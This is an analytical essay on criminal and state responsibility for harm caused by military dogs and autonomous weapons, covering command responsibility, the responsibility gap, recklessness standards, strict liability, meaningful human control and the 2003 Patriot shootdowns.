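A commander who orders his handlers to release dogs at civilians is liable for his own order, so the prosecutor does not need Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which covers commanders' liability for crimes by their subordinates. If he only neglects to check for civilians, he may have breached Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to take precautions. Spadaro (2023) points out in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that international law does not make this breach a crime in itself, though the state may have to answer for it. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, convicting an individual does not release the state from its own responsibility.

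### Why neither a dog nor a machine is a subordinate

To hold a commander responsible for a subordinate's crime, a prosecutor must first prove that the subordinate committed one. That proof is missing when a dog runs under a school bus or a drone misidentifies the bus as a troop carrier, because neither has criminal intent.

Spadaro finds the other elements almost as hard to apply. The trial judges in the Bemba case listed signs of effective control, such as the power to give orders, to promote and discipline soldiers, and to send units into battle and withdraw them. A handler can also send a dog into battle and withdraw it. But commanders make the same decisions about rifles and artillery, which nobody considers subordinates. She argues that control over a tool differs in kind from authority over a person.

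The doctrine also requires a superior to be able to punish a subordinate's crime, or at least report it to someone who can prosecute it. No commander could fulfil that duty for a dog or a machine. A handler can give a dog a shock, which he couldn't do to a drone, but that is a training method rather than punishment for a crime.

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, take the opposite view. As Spadaro summarises their argument, a commander's power to direct, limit and withdraw an autonomous weapon is similar enough to his power over soldiers for command responsibility to apply. They also think a superior can be responsible for a forbidden act even if whoever committed it had no guilty mind. If a soldier kills civilians while insane, he may escape punishment, but the killing is still unlawful, and a superior who could have prevented it may still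 be liable. They would treat a machine the same way.

Spadaro replies that insanity is an exception for a being that can normally form intent, which a machine never can. Her reply is convincing, and the example of dogs strengthens it. If the practical ability to direct and withdraw something were enough to make someone its legal superior, every dog handler would be one, and his dog's accidents would count as its crimes. Anyone who accepts this reasoning for drones would need to explain why it does not apply to dogs.

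Command responsibility still applies between people. If a handler commits a war crime with a dog, his commander may be liable for letting it happen. The same is true of an operator's commander, and possibly of a programmer's superior. But this liability is derivative, so it does not arise if the handler, operator or programmer has committed no crime.

### Proposals to extend the doctrine

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, suggested in a 2013 report that states consider command responsibility as a solution for what he called lethal autonomous robots. He saw a difficulty with the doctrine's knowledge requirement, because a commander might not understand a robot's programming well enough to foresee what it would do. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) raises the same concern about commanders' technical expertise.

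States could extend the doctrine by amending the Rome Statute, by making a new treaty, or by changing their own military codes until customary law followed. Spadaro doubts that they should. She argues that if a commander were liable without any crime by a human subordinate, he would in effect be guilty of negligence whenever a machine under his nominal control went wrong, even though criminal law generally does not punish people without fault.

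Her objection exposes an oddity in the present rules. A commander who should have known that his soldiers were murdering civilians can be guilty of a war crime, even if he was only careless, but one who carelessly releases a dog that kills civilians is normally not guilty under the Rome Statute. The "should have known" standard applies only to crimes that other people commit. To convict a commander for his own attack, the prosecutor has to prove intent and knowledge. The victims' families are unlikely to see much difference, though careless supervision of murderers may well be worse than careless use of a weapon. National law can fill part of the gap, since many countries punish negligent killing or neglect of duty.

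In 2016, Jens David Ohlin proposed basing responsibility instead on the known and unjustifiable risk a person takes by using the weapon. This approach no longer treats the machine as a subordinate, and it is also easier to apply to a dog.

### The responsibility gap in premises

Philosophers had meanwhile argued that the problem went deeper than the wording of a statute. In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn, since their makers and operators can no longer predict what they will do. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. A responsibility gap is a case of serious harm for which no person can fairly be held to account. Put together, the argument runs:

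1. An autonomous weapon will sometimes kill people whom it would be a crime for a soldier to kill.
2. We can fairly blame a person for a killing only if that person intended it, or could have foreseen and prevented it.
3. In some of these cases, no programmer, operator or commander intended the killing or could have foreseen and prevented it.
4. We cannot fairly blame the weapon, because it has no moral understanding and cannot suffer punishment.
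5. In those cases, therefore, we can fairly blame nobody.
6. A just war requires that someone can answer for every wrongful killing.
7. Armies should therefore not use autonomous weapons.

Every step up to the fifth applies equally to a dog, which can surprise its handler and which nobody thinks deserves blame. If the argument works, armies have been creating responsibility gaps for as long as they have released animals in battle, and the gap is not specific to machines. Sparrow could reply that anti-tank dogs were wrong for the same reason, so this does not refute the argument.

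The third premise is the most doubtful. A handler may be unable to predict where a particular dog will run and still know that some dogs run the wrong way. If a dog that has bitten people before bites again, we blame its owner, even if he could not have predicted whom it would bite. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, speaks of "predictable unpredictability" and thinks an operator could hardly plead ignorance if he kept using a weapon that had acted unpredictably before. The premise remains plausible for an agent with a good record that fails in a way nobody had reason to expect.

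The sixth premise is also disputable. If a normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills a family, there may be nobody to blame, but few people conclude that all missiles are immoral. Sparrow needs to show either that such accidents would be much more common with autonomous weapons or that a machine's choice of target makes the accidents worse.

### Blaming whoever took the risk

The usual reply is that the person who releases the agent can be guilty of recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious and unjustifiable risk. In 2021, Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, examined how far the crime of attacking civilians could cover recklessness. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025), she expects courts to move from asking whether people meant to hit civilians to asking which risks they could foresee and understand.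 She also expects more cases about failure to supervise, because supervision will often be the only task left to people.

Whether recklessness is enough depends on the law the court applies. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", which includes recklessness according to the ICRC's commentary. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. Under its Article 30, a person intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Spadaro explains that the International Criminal Court's appeals judges have interpreted such awareness as requiring virtual certainty.

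These standards can diverge even when everyone agrees on the risk. Suppose each dog has a 5% chance of blowing up a civilian vehicle, and the handler knows it. For one release, 5% is far from virtually certain, though it may be reckless. If a commander orders a hundred releases and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one such death is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The commander can be almost certain that some of his dogs will hit civilians, even though no handler can be almost certain that his own dog will. It is unclear whether a court would add up the risk across all the dogs. A general who orders thousands of artillery rounds is also practically certain that some will hit civilians, and the law allows this if he aims at military targets, takes precautions and does not expect excessive harm. The commander's near-certainty therefore does not make him guilty, but he could not claim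 to be surprised by the first death.

A 2007 judgment suggests how a court might judge the use of a weapon that nobody can aim. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić, a leader of the Croatian Serbs, partly for firing Orkan rockets at Zagreb. The judges found that the rockets could not hit a specific target at that range, and treated their use on a city as an attack on civilians. By this reasoning, choosing a weapon too inaccurate for the place where it is used can itself be good evidence of a crime.

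### Four releases under today's law

The first three cases ask how a court would judge releases like the Red Army's if they happened now.

A handler sends a dog at a tank. In trials it has always run to the tank, but this time it swerves under an ambulance and kills the people inside. The handler did not intend this and had no reason to expect it, so he has probably committed no war crime. If so, his commander is not liable under Article 28 either. Spadaro reaches the same result for the first malfunction of an autonomous weapon. The answer would be less certain if the handler knew the army had tested the dog only on empty ground, because he could not have relied on those trials to predict what it would do in traffic. But even foolish ignorance of a risk is usually negligence rather than recklessness.

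Suppose a commander has read Vinogradsky's report of dogs running back to the trenches. He releases more dogs in front of a village, and one runs back and kills villagers. He cannot claim he did not know that dogs turned back under fire, so a prosecutor would have a reasonable case under a recklessness standard. The case would still be difficult under the Rome Statute, because one dog's return is likely but not virtually certain.

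If the returning dog kills only Soviet soldiers, their deaths are a matter for military discipline, since the rules on attacking civilians do not cover an army's accidents with its own men. The 1943 ban on using dogs alongside Soviet tanks proves that officers knew the dogs could run to the wrong tank, but it is weaker evidence that they knew the dogs might run to a farm tractor. Anyone who had watched trainers feed dogs under tractors could have guessed that danger, however.

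The knowledge also has to reach the right person. The army ordered dog companies to Mozhaisk and Volokolamsk on 14 October 1941, two days before the date on Vinogradsky's report, so the report could not have warned whoever gave the order. If a senior officer had read the report but the handler had not, the handler would probably be innocent. A prosecutor would then have to charge the officer directly for ordering the dogs' release, because Article 28 applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime.

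A commander can learn more from a drone's first failure than from a dog's, because drones with the same software share their faults. Spadaro thinks that once superiors and operators are on notice of a fault, a superior may have to stop using the system until engineers have corrected it. A software update could make this duty less clear, because the operator may honestly believe that the new version has removed the fault. A court would then have to ask what tests he had seen.

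In the earlier example, a tank stands in a village street with three civilian lorries. If the handler knows that his dog runs to any large vehicle, and so has a 75% chance of reaching a lorry, releasing it is reckless by almost any measure. Additional Protocol I would probably support a conviction, and a court following the Martić judgment might treat the release as an attack on civilians. He might still escape conviction under a strict reading of the Rome Statute, because a 75% chance is not virtual certainty.

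Command responsibility also works normally here. If releasing the dog is a crime, the handler is the human subordinate who committed it, so the dog's lack of guilt is as irrelevant as a rifle's would be. A company commander who knew his handlers were doing this and could have stopped them, but did nothing, would also be liable.

In 2003 and 2004, army dog handlers at Abu Ghraib, an American prison in Iraq, used their dogs to terrify prisoners. Courts martial convicted two of the handlers, Sergeants Michael Smith and Santos Cardona, in 2006. Smith received about six months in prison, and Cardona received 90 days of hard labour without confinement. The dogs did what their handlers wanted, so their involvement did not make it harder to assign responsibility.

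The army reprimanded Colonel Thomas Pappas, who commanded the military intelligence brigade at the prison, and fined him $8,000, partly because he had allowed dogs in interrogations without approval from above. He was disciplined but not criminally convicted, even though human subordinates had committed crimes in this case. Command responsibility can fit the facts of a case and still have no effect if nobody prosecutes.

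A case from the West Bank also involved obedience. *Unleashing terror*, an investigation by the Dutch research group SOMO, reports that in 2014 Israeli soldiers filmed themselves shouting "Bite him!" while their dog attacked 16-year-old Hamzeh Abu Hashem. If the film shows what SOMO describes, the handler's intent is easier to prove than intent would be in almost any accident with an autonomous weapon.

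### Responsibility spread through an army

The handler is only the last of several people who shape what a dog does. Someone bred it, someone trained it, one officer declared it ready, and another sent it to a particular street. Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* argues that responsibility in war has always been shared like this, and so does not disappear when a machine does the killing.

Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier who, with others from his platoon, raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old Iraqi girl and killed her family during a deployment that began in 2005. The army had given Green a waiver for his criminal record. Before the murders, he told a combat stress team four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and he wrote on a form that he had no interests other than killing Iraqis. His leaders kept him on armed duty. Schieman holds them partly to blame because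 they had reason to think Green was incapable of killing discriminately and still let him serve as a soldier. He thinks the same reasoning applies to commanders who give a machine a task beyond its abilities.

Schieman's argument applies even better to dogs. An officer who uses a gun-shy dog under shellfire has ignored a limit he could have observed himself. But the argument is mainly about moral blame. Green was a murderer, so his superiors had a crime to prevent. If a machine kills by mistake, several people may each deserve a little blame while none meets the standard for a criminal conviction.

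Heller thinks the law can handle cases involving many participants. In one of his examples, an autonomous weapon mistakes policemen for soldiers because of their uniforms. The officer who activated it did not know about this weakness, but the programmer who tested it did, so the programmer can be guilty of aiding and abetting. But aiding and abetting normally requires someone else to commit the crime, and on these facts the officer is innocent. A prosecutor might do better to charge the programmer with committing the crime through another person, which the Rome Statute allows even if that person is not criminally responsible. The programmer would still need the required intent and knowledge, and the prosecutor might struggle to prove more than a vague awareness that someone could misuse the system.

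It is easier to trace who knew about a fault in a machine than in an animal. Heller points out that a drone's logs and a company's test reports can show who knew and when. Historians have no such record of who read Vinogradsky's report.

Bo is less optimistic about where the blame will go. After some aviation accidents, investigators and the public kept focusing on the pilot even though automated systems were doing more and more of the flying. She sees the same tendency in accidents with self-driving cars. The operator of an autonomous weapon is the easiest person to find, but the people who prepare its training data, choose its target categories and set its thresholds all influence what it hits.

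### Heller's comparison with human soldiers

Heller accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill people without anyone being criminally responsible, but he argues that human soldiers do too. A soldier who honestly takes an ambulance for an enemy tank has not committed a war crime, even if he was grossly negligent, and his commander cannot be liable for a crime that did not happen. Heller thinks the important question is whether machines will make such mistakes more often than people. He expects machines eventually to make them less often, because people in combat are tired, frightened and prone to bias.

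This is a good answer to anyone who thinks human warfare leaves no gaps. It also applies to dogs, since a handler can misidentify a target just as his dog can. But Bo objects that there are no reliable statistics on how often human soldiers misidentify targets, so nobody knows what error rate the machines have to beat. She adds that a weapon's measured accuracy may not hold when conditions in the field differ from those in its training and test data.

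Bo also argues that human error and machine error mix in practice, so she rejects the choice between them. She cites a report by +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as possible targets. One source said that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. If such a strike kills the wrong man, the mistake comes partly from the software and partly from a procedure that left officers no time to find it. Under Heller's argument, this would be a human decision, although the human contributed very little to it.

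Even if Heller is right about accuracy, fewer mistakes would not help the remaining victims hold anyone to account. Bo argues that the existing accountability gap for human mistakes is a failing of the law, and that states should narrow it instead of using it as a benchmark. They could do this by punishing reckless attacks more consistently, whatever the weapon.

### Making the state pay

Crootof's article *War Torts* (2016) starts from the same difficulty, that no individual is directly liable if nobody intended a violation or acted recklessly. She proposes a remedy outside criminal law, in which states would be strictly liable for serious violations of the laws of war that their autonomous weapons cause. A victim would have to prove that the weapon caused the harm but not that anyone was at fault.

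Many legal systems hold the keeper of a dangerous wild animal liable for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful. If a tiger escapes from a well-built cage and mauls a neighbour, its keeper still has to pay, because somebody who brings an unusual danger into a neighbourhood should pay for the harm it causes. An army that releases an agent it cannot recall is in a similar position, so the comparison between animals and machines holds well on this point.

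Strict liability closes only part of the gap. It compensates victims and gives the army a financial reason to test its weapons, but it punishes nobody, and a rich state may simply pay. States would also have to agree to it, and few have been eager to pay even for violations by their armed forces, for which they are already legally responsible.

Crootof's discussion of child soldiers suggests another approach. Recruiting them is a crime, so a prosecutor can charge the recruiter without proving that he foresaw what any child would do. States could similarly make it a crime to release a particular kind of weapon in a particular place, such as releasing a weapon in a town when it cannot tell a bus from a tank. Crootof thinks a general ban on autonomous weapons is unlikely, but a narrower offence would need less agreement and would avoid the question of whether the weapon can commit a crime.

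### The death of Muhammed Bhar

A recent death in Gaza shows how much can depend on what people do after an animal attacks. On 3 July 2024, Israeli soldiers raided a home in Shuja'iyya, a district of Gaza City, and sent in a dog. It attacked Muhammed Bhar, a 24-year-old man with Down's syndrome and autism. His mother told the BBC that it bit his chest and hand while he patted its head and said "enough, my dear" (Dawn, 2024).

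The army said that its soldiers gave him initial medical treatment in a separate room and urged the family to leave because of the fighting. A rocket-propelled grenade then hit a tank outside, killing one soldier and wounding others. According to the army's statement, quoted in The National (2024), the troops treating him left to help the wounded soldiers, and he "likely remained alone in the building". The family said the soldiers had ordered them out without letting them see him or take him along. They found him dead when they returned days later. There was no post-mortem, so it is unclear which injury killed him or whether treatment would have saved him.

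An army spokesperson said the military "regrets the harm to civilians during the fighting", according to Middle East Eye. The charity Islamic Relief, whose sponsorship programme had supported Bhar, called for an independent international investigation. The army later said it had reviewed 150 incidents in Gaza and decided five cases, according to PBS's *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab*. Bhar's death was not among the five, which concerned Hind Rajab and her family, a group of paramedics, and three attacks on aid workers. No inquiry into his death seems to have published a result.

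A court would have to judge the attack separately from the decision to leave a badly wounded civilian alone. For the attack, it would need to know whether the handler told the dog to bite, whether he saw whom it had attacked, and how quickly he called it off. The public accounts do not settle these questions. Humans decided to leave the civilian, so the dog's independence has no bearing on that decision. The laws of war require armies to care for the wounded as far as they can. The soldiers could argue that they had to save their own men first, but they would find it harder to explain why the family could not take the civilian along, if the family's account is true.

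Earlier attacks could help show what the commanders knew. About a week before the raid, a video had shown an army dog mauling an elderly Palestinian woman in her bed. According to The Algemeiner's *Hamas Abducts and Kills Israeli Military Dog* (2024), the army replied that it had lost contact with the dog, that Hamas had captured the animal, and that nobody had ordered it to harm civilians. Even by the army's account, its commanders knew by then that a dog out of contact could attack a helpless person. It is unknown whether the unit that raided Bhar's home had learned of this.

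### Cases and proposals in 2025 and 2026

According to Bo, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system by May 2025, so any account of how courts will apply recklessness or command responsibility is a prediction. The UN talks on autonomous weapons cannot settle who should answer for a machine's mistakes, because they have no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

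Recent action over army dogs has focused more on suppliers. Abu Hashem, the boy bitten in 2014, sued Four Winds K9, the Dutch company that supplied dogs to the Israeli army's canine unit. The National's *Dogs used in Israel's war crimes at heart of Dutch genocide case* (2025) reports that the company agreed in 2018 to pay him an undisclosed sum, and that the supply of dogs had become an issue in a new Dutch court case by November 2025. A claim against a supplier can bring a victim money without proof that any soldier committed a crime, but the army whose soldiers released the dog pays nothing.

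In 2025, six members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission about exports of these dogs. Their question, *The export and use of European dogs as weapons against Palestinian civilians* (Hazekamp, Everding and colleagues), cites 146 attacks on civilians since October 2023 that Euro-Med Human Rights Monitor had documented. The count comes from an advocacy group and does not establish how many of the dogs were obeying orders. But a commander who knew of even a few such reports could no longer treat the next attack as unforeseeable. The members also noted that European Union rules do not classify military dogs as weapons.

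## Meaningful human control after release

A court can act only after an attack, and it may find nobody to convict when a dog or a drone has killed the wrong people. Many governments and campaigners therefore want rules on how much control people must have while they can still prevent the harm. This standard is usually called meaningful human control. States have not agreed on a definition, and the standard is hardest to apply after release.

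### From a campaign group to the UN talks

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. The group's *Killer Robots* (2013) replied to the British government's promise that weapons would always operate under human control. The group found this promise hard to reconcile with a 2011 Ministry of Defence paper, which described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step". The ministry thought such an attack would be legal if the control system could properly assess necessity, distinction and proportionality.

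The group argued that a promise of human control alone rules out very little, because somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission. It wanted the operator and planners of each attack to know enough about the target area, the reason for choosing the target and the likely effects. It also wanted a person to have to start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack to be accountable for the result. The handler at Kursk started each attack himself and could see the tank, but he couldn't know what his dog would do if a shell landed nearby.

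According to the Australian Army Research Centre, human control became a major theme of the first UN meeting on autonomous weapons, which 87 countries attended in May 2014. Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported requiring it for individual attacks. But many people shortened "meaningful human control over individual attacks" to "meaningful human control". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that the short form could refer to control over weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks.

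Human Rights Watch (2016) and Article 36 may disagree about a handler who releases a dog at three tanks. Human Rights Watch requires people to control both the selection of targets and the decision to attack them. The handler lacks control by that standard because the dog picks the tank. Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several specific targets, so its standard might be met if the handler had looked at all three tanks and wanted to destroy any one of them.

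In a background paper for the UN talks, Article 36 (2016) based the standard on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control. The second is that someone who presses "fire" at every computer prompt, without understanding the situation, has no real control either. The paper lists what control requires: predictable and reliable technology that its users understand, accurate information, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. When critics called the word "meaningful" vague, the group replied that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until states worked out the details.

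The paper's more important warning is against defining "attack" too broadly. The laws of war require commanders to judge each attack separately. If an army called a week-long hunt across a province one attack, its commander would judge only once, at the start, and the machine would make all the later choices. Article 36 therefore wants a human to make a new judgement before a machine goes on from one attack to the next.

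### Limits on target, place and duration

For any given environment, Article 36 argues, people have less control over a weapon that works for longer or covers a larger area, because they know less about what it will encounter. A simple model shows how quickly this uncertainty grows. Suppose civilians enter an area at random, at an average rate of r per square kilometre per hour. The chance that at least one enters an area A during a time t is

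1 − e^(−rAt)

Let r be 0.02 civilian arrivals per square kilometre per hour, an invented rate for a thinly populated region. A strip 120 metres wide and 100 metres deep, like those at Kursk, covers 0.012 square kilometres. A dog running at 12 km/h crosses it in 30 seconds, so the chance that a civilian arrives during the run is about two in a million. If a drone searches 25 square kilometres for eight hours, the chance is 98%. The formula leaves out civilians already in the area, so the commander still has to look for them. Article 36 also points out that a large area of open sea may be easier to understand than a small area on land.

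The ICRC proposed limits of this kind in 2021. Its proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature. The proposal would also limit where, for how long and on what scale armies used them, generally confining them to places without civilians. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

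Limits on area and duration work only if the animal or drone stays within them. A dog that panics and disappears with a live charge has left the area its handler intended, and its mission has no set end. Engineers can give a drone a timer and a geofence, software that keeps it inside a set area. The timer is more robust, since a geofence usually depends on satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam.

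### Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions

In their 2018 article *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked what makes control meaningful. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person controls an action if it comes from the person's own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this theory to systems made up of people, machines and institutions, and proposed two conditions for meaningful control.

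One of the proposed conditions for meaningful human control is called tracking. It requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a school bus in the street would be a reason to hold back, the system must hold back when one is there. The machine does not have to understand the reason, as long as its behaviour changes when the reason applies.

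The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who helps design or use the weapon understands what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. If nobody meets this condition, a harmful attack may leave a responsibility gap.

Neither condition requires anyone to hold a leash or watch a screen. A dog that reliably ignored every vehicle except enemy tanks would track its handler's reasons even out of sight. The Soviet dogs did not, because they had not learned to tell the two sides' tanks apart. A dog that follows a proxy cue, such as loose earth, seems to track those reasons until the cue appears without the target or the target without the cue.

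Testers can check for tracking by changing one fact at a time, such as by adding a bus to the scene or putting a red cross on the truck, and seeing whether the weapon still fires. The theory does not specify how many such changes a weapon must respond to, or how reliably, so states would still need to set a threshold. The theory is also harder to apply when people in the same army disagree about what counts as a reason to stop.

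### The American standard of human judgment

The Pentagon avoids the word "control" and instead requires, in Directive 3000.09, designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and that a person need not control it by hand. At Kursk, the judgment would lie in choosing which dog to release, when, and at which tank, so the standard could be met even though nobody could call the dog back.

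This flexibility is useful against incoming missiles, because a person approving every shot would often be too slow. But the directive sets no minimum, so the army that wants to use a weapon also decides how much judgment is appropriate. Britain uses a similar phrase. According to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, the British government considers it unacceptable for weapons to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

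The American rules overlap with the ICRC's proposal more than the dispute over wording suggests. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request the operator's input. The main differences are that the ICRC wants binding international limits and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

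Anthropic, the American AI company, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

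### The Navy's dolphins and sea lions

The US Navy trains bottlenose dolphins and sea lions to find mines, recover objects and, in limited circumstances, intercept divers. In *Analogies in War*, a 2016 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Heather Roff, who had worked with Article 36 on meaningful human control, argues that these animals are an example of such control. They work in open water, where their trainers can't see or direct them, and they adapt to changes on their own.

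Roff thinks people keep control through what they do before the animal swims off. The trainer and the animal are a permanent team with separate tasks, and the trainer must ensure that the animal is properly trained, certified and assigned. Trainers also need certification and supervision. If a mission fails, the cause may lie anywhere in this system. She concludes that an autonomous weapon that learns cannot sit in a warehouse after a single review, as a shell can. It needs continual training in realistic conditions and limits on time, distance and space.

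Roff cites Florida v. Harris, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2013, to show that training can justify trust. A police officer stopped Clayton Harris's truck, and the officer's dog, Aldo, alerted at the door handle. The officer searched the truck and found methamphetamine ingredients, but none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect. At a later stop, Aldo alerted again and the officer found nothing of interest. Florida's highest court wanted records of how often Aldo had been wrong in the field.

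The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that good results in a certification or training programme can be enough reason to trust a dog's alert, though the defendant must have a chance to challenge the evidence. She argued that field records can mislead. If a dog misses drugs in a car, nobody searches the car, so the miss never appears in the records. A dog may also react correctly to the smell of drugs that are no longer there, which looks like a false alert. Controlled tests avoid these problems because the testers know where the drugs are.

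The mine dogs support Kagan's doubts about field records, since the records from Vietnam left out the mines that everyone missed. But they also show that trials are not enough, because British dogs with an excellent trial result did badly on a real minefield. The stakes are also lower in a car search, where the driver loses some time and privacy if the police are wrong. Police need only a fair probability of finding evidence to search a car, which would be far too low a standard for killing someone.

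The case supports Roff's emphasis on continued practice better than it supports reliance on certificates. Aldo's certificate had expired before the first stop, but he and his handler trained about four hours a week. Operators of a model with frozen weights would need regular tests for a different reason, to find out whether the enemy, the weather or the sensors have changed since the last test.

The comparison is weakest at the moment of attack. As Roff acknowledges, the Navy's animals are not armed. A dolphin that finds a possible mine normally returns and signals its trainer, who decides whether to send it back with a marker. An autonomous weapon omits this second human decision, between finding an object and acting on it. If a dolphin mistakes a rock for a mine, divers waste an hour. Roff describes how the Navy organises control but gives no figures for how often the animals make mistakes,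 so readers cannot judge from her argument how well that control works.

Newspapers reported in 2003 that a dolphin called Takoma had gone missing while searching for mines near the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr. The story, often told as a desertion, is unconfirmed, and no public Navy record seems to support it. If true, it would show that a trainer can be unable to recall even a certified animal, though an absence of a day or two would not prove that the training had failed.

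### Control before release, during action and as a last resort

People can control an agent by preparing it before release, by intervening while it acts, or, as a last resort, by destroying it. Each of the animal cases relied on a different mix of these methods.

| Animal | Before release | During action | Last resort | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet anti-tank dog | Regular practice, short release distances, no Soviet tanks nearby | Almost nothing, except perhaps shouting | Shooting the dog | Dogs absent from the front for practice, handlers close to enemy tanks |
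| Mine-detection dog | Decoys, blind tests, fresh training lanes | Often a leash, and a handler who watches the dog | Seldom needed, because the dog is unarmed | Thousands of acres for training, a person near the mines |
| War elephant | Getting used to noise and to pigs | A driver with a goad | The driver's chisel | A driver exposed to javelins, the loss of a valuable animal |
| Navy dolphin or sea lion | Training and certificates for animal and trainer | The animal returns and the trainer decides | None known | A permanent team, and time for each report |

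Controlling an animal or a weapon during action has generally put a person in danger or slowed the work. A leash keeps the handler within a few metres of whatever the dog finds. A radio link lets a drone operator stay far away, but it may reveal his position and the enemy can jam it.

Intervention also takes time. A dog running at 12 to 15 km/h, the speed at which dogs met tanks in the Kubinka trials, covers 75 to 100 metres in 18 to 30 seconds. In that time, its handler would have to notice the mistake, decide what to do and make the dog obey. The Soviet officers shortened the run to improve the odds before release, but this gave up whatever chance they had of recalling the dog.

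An operator who destroys a drone loses much less than a driver who killed his elephant with the chisel. The elephant had taken years to train, and the driver had to kill it while riding it. The operator loses only equipment, so he can act at the first sign of trouble, but it may be difficult to get the command to the drone. Even a successful self-destruction may hurt someone if the explosive goes off over a town.

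Several layers of control protect people only if the layers fail for different reasons. Suppose a weapon goes wrong in 10% of releases, the operator fails to stop it in half of those cases, and the self-destruct device fails one time in five (all invented figures). If these failures are independent, harm follows in

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1%

of releases. But if jamming causes the original error and also blocks both the recall signal and the self-destruct command, all 10% may end in harm. A timer inside the weapon costs little and still works when the radio does not.

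### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An elephant driver could lose control of his animal even though he was present for the whole attack. Something similar happened with the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. Its computer tracks and classifies objects in the air, and the crew can either decide whether to fire or let the system fire by itself. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

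On the night of 22–23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery electronically checked whether the aircraft was friendly but got no reply, probably because of a power failure on board, according to the British inquiry. The Patriot crew thought a missile was heading towards them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

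A person decided to shoot, so this attack would satisfy any rule that requires only a positive human action. But the crew relied on the computer's classification and had hardly any independent information to check it against. They had also experienced a distribution shift: the inquiry found that they had trained to recognise generic threats, not those specific to Iraq, and had not focused on spotting false alarms.

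The second shootdown, on 2 April, involved a misunderstanding about what a Patriot battery would do. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the Patriot network falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile. An officer ordered a battery to ready its launchers, without intending it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The missiles hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

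A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. There had also been millions of occasions on which a Patriot could have observed a friendly aircraft, so even very rare errors could kill. If the computer makes a dangerous error with probability p, and the crew catches a share q of these errors, the rate of wrongful shots is

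p(1 − q)

In a hypothetical case, a weapon makes one error in every million encounters. Over three million encounters, an army should expect three wrongful shots if the crew catches none of the errors, but only 0.3 if it catches 90%. A human supervisor adds safety only by catching errors, and the share caught depends on time, independent information and practice with false alarms. Israeli officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target suggested by Lavender, an AI targeting system, and so little time would keep that share small.

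The two Patriot incidents show that a rule requiring a person in the loop needs to specify what that person must know and be able to do. Human supervision may still have prevented other shootdowns, since crews may have rejected false alarms that nobody recorded.

### The cases for a ban, for regulation and for existing law

Supporters of a ban argue that gradual limits will erode in war. Human Rights Watch holds that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can ensure that people keep control over individual attacks. Article 36 adds that a ban would stigmatize these weapons and so discourage even states that did not join. Its deeper argument, which does not depend on how accurate the machines become, is that the laws of war are addressed to people, who can choose to obey them, and that an army gives up that choice when it programs its legal judgements into a machine.

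The history of the anti-tank dogs supports the worry about erosion, since some Soviet commanders expected much longer runs than the instructions allowed. But a complete ban would also cover the guns that ships use to shoot down missiles, and these guns protect sailors and seldom endanger civilians. Exempting them would require a definition of sufficient control, which the ban was supposed to make unnecessary.

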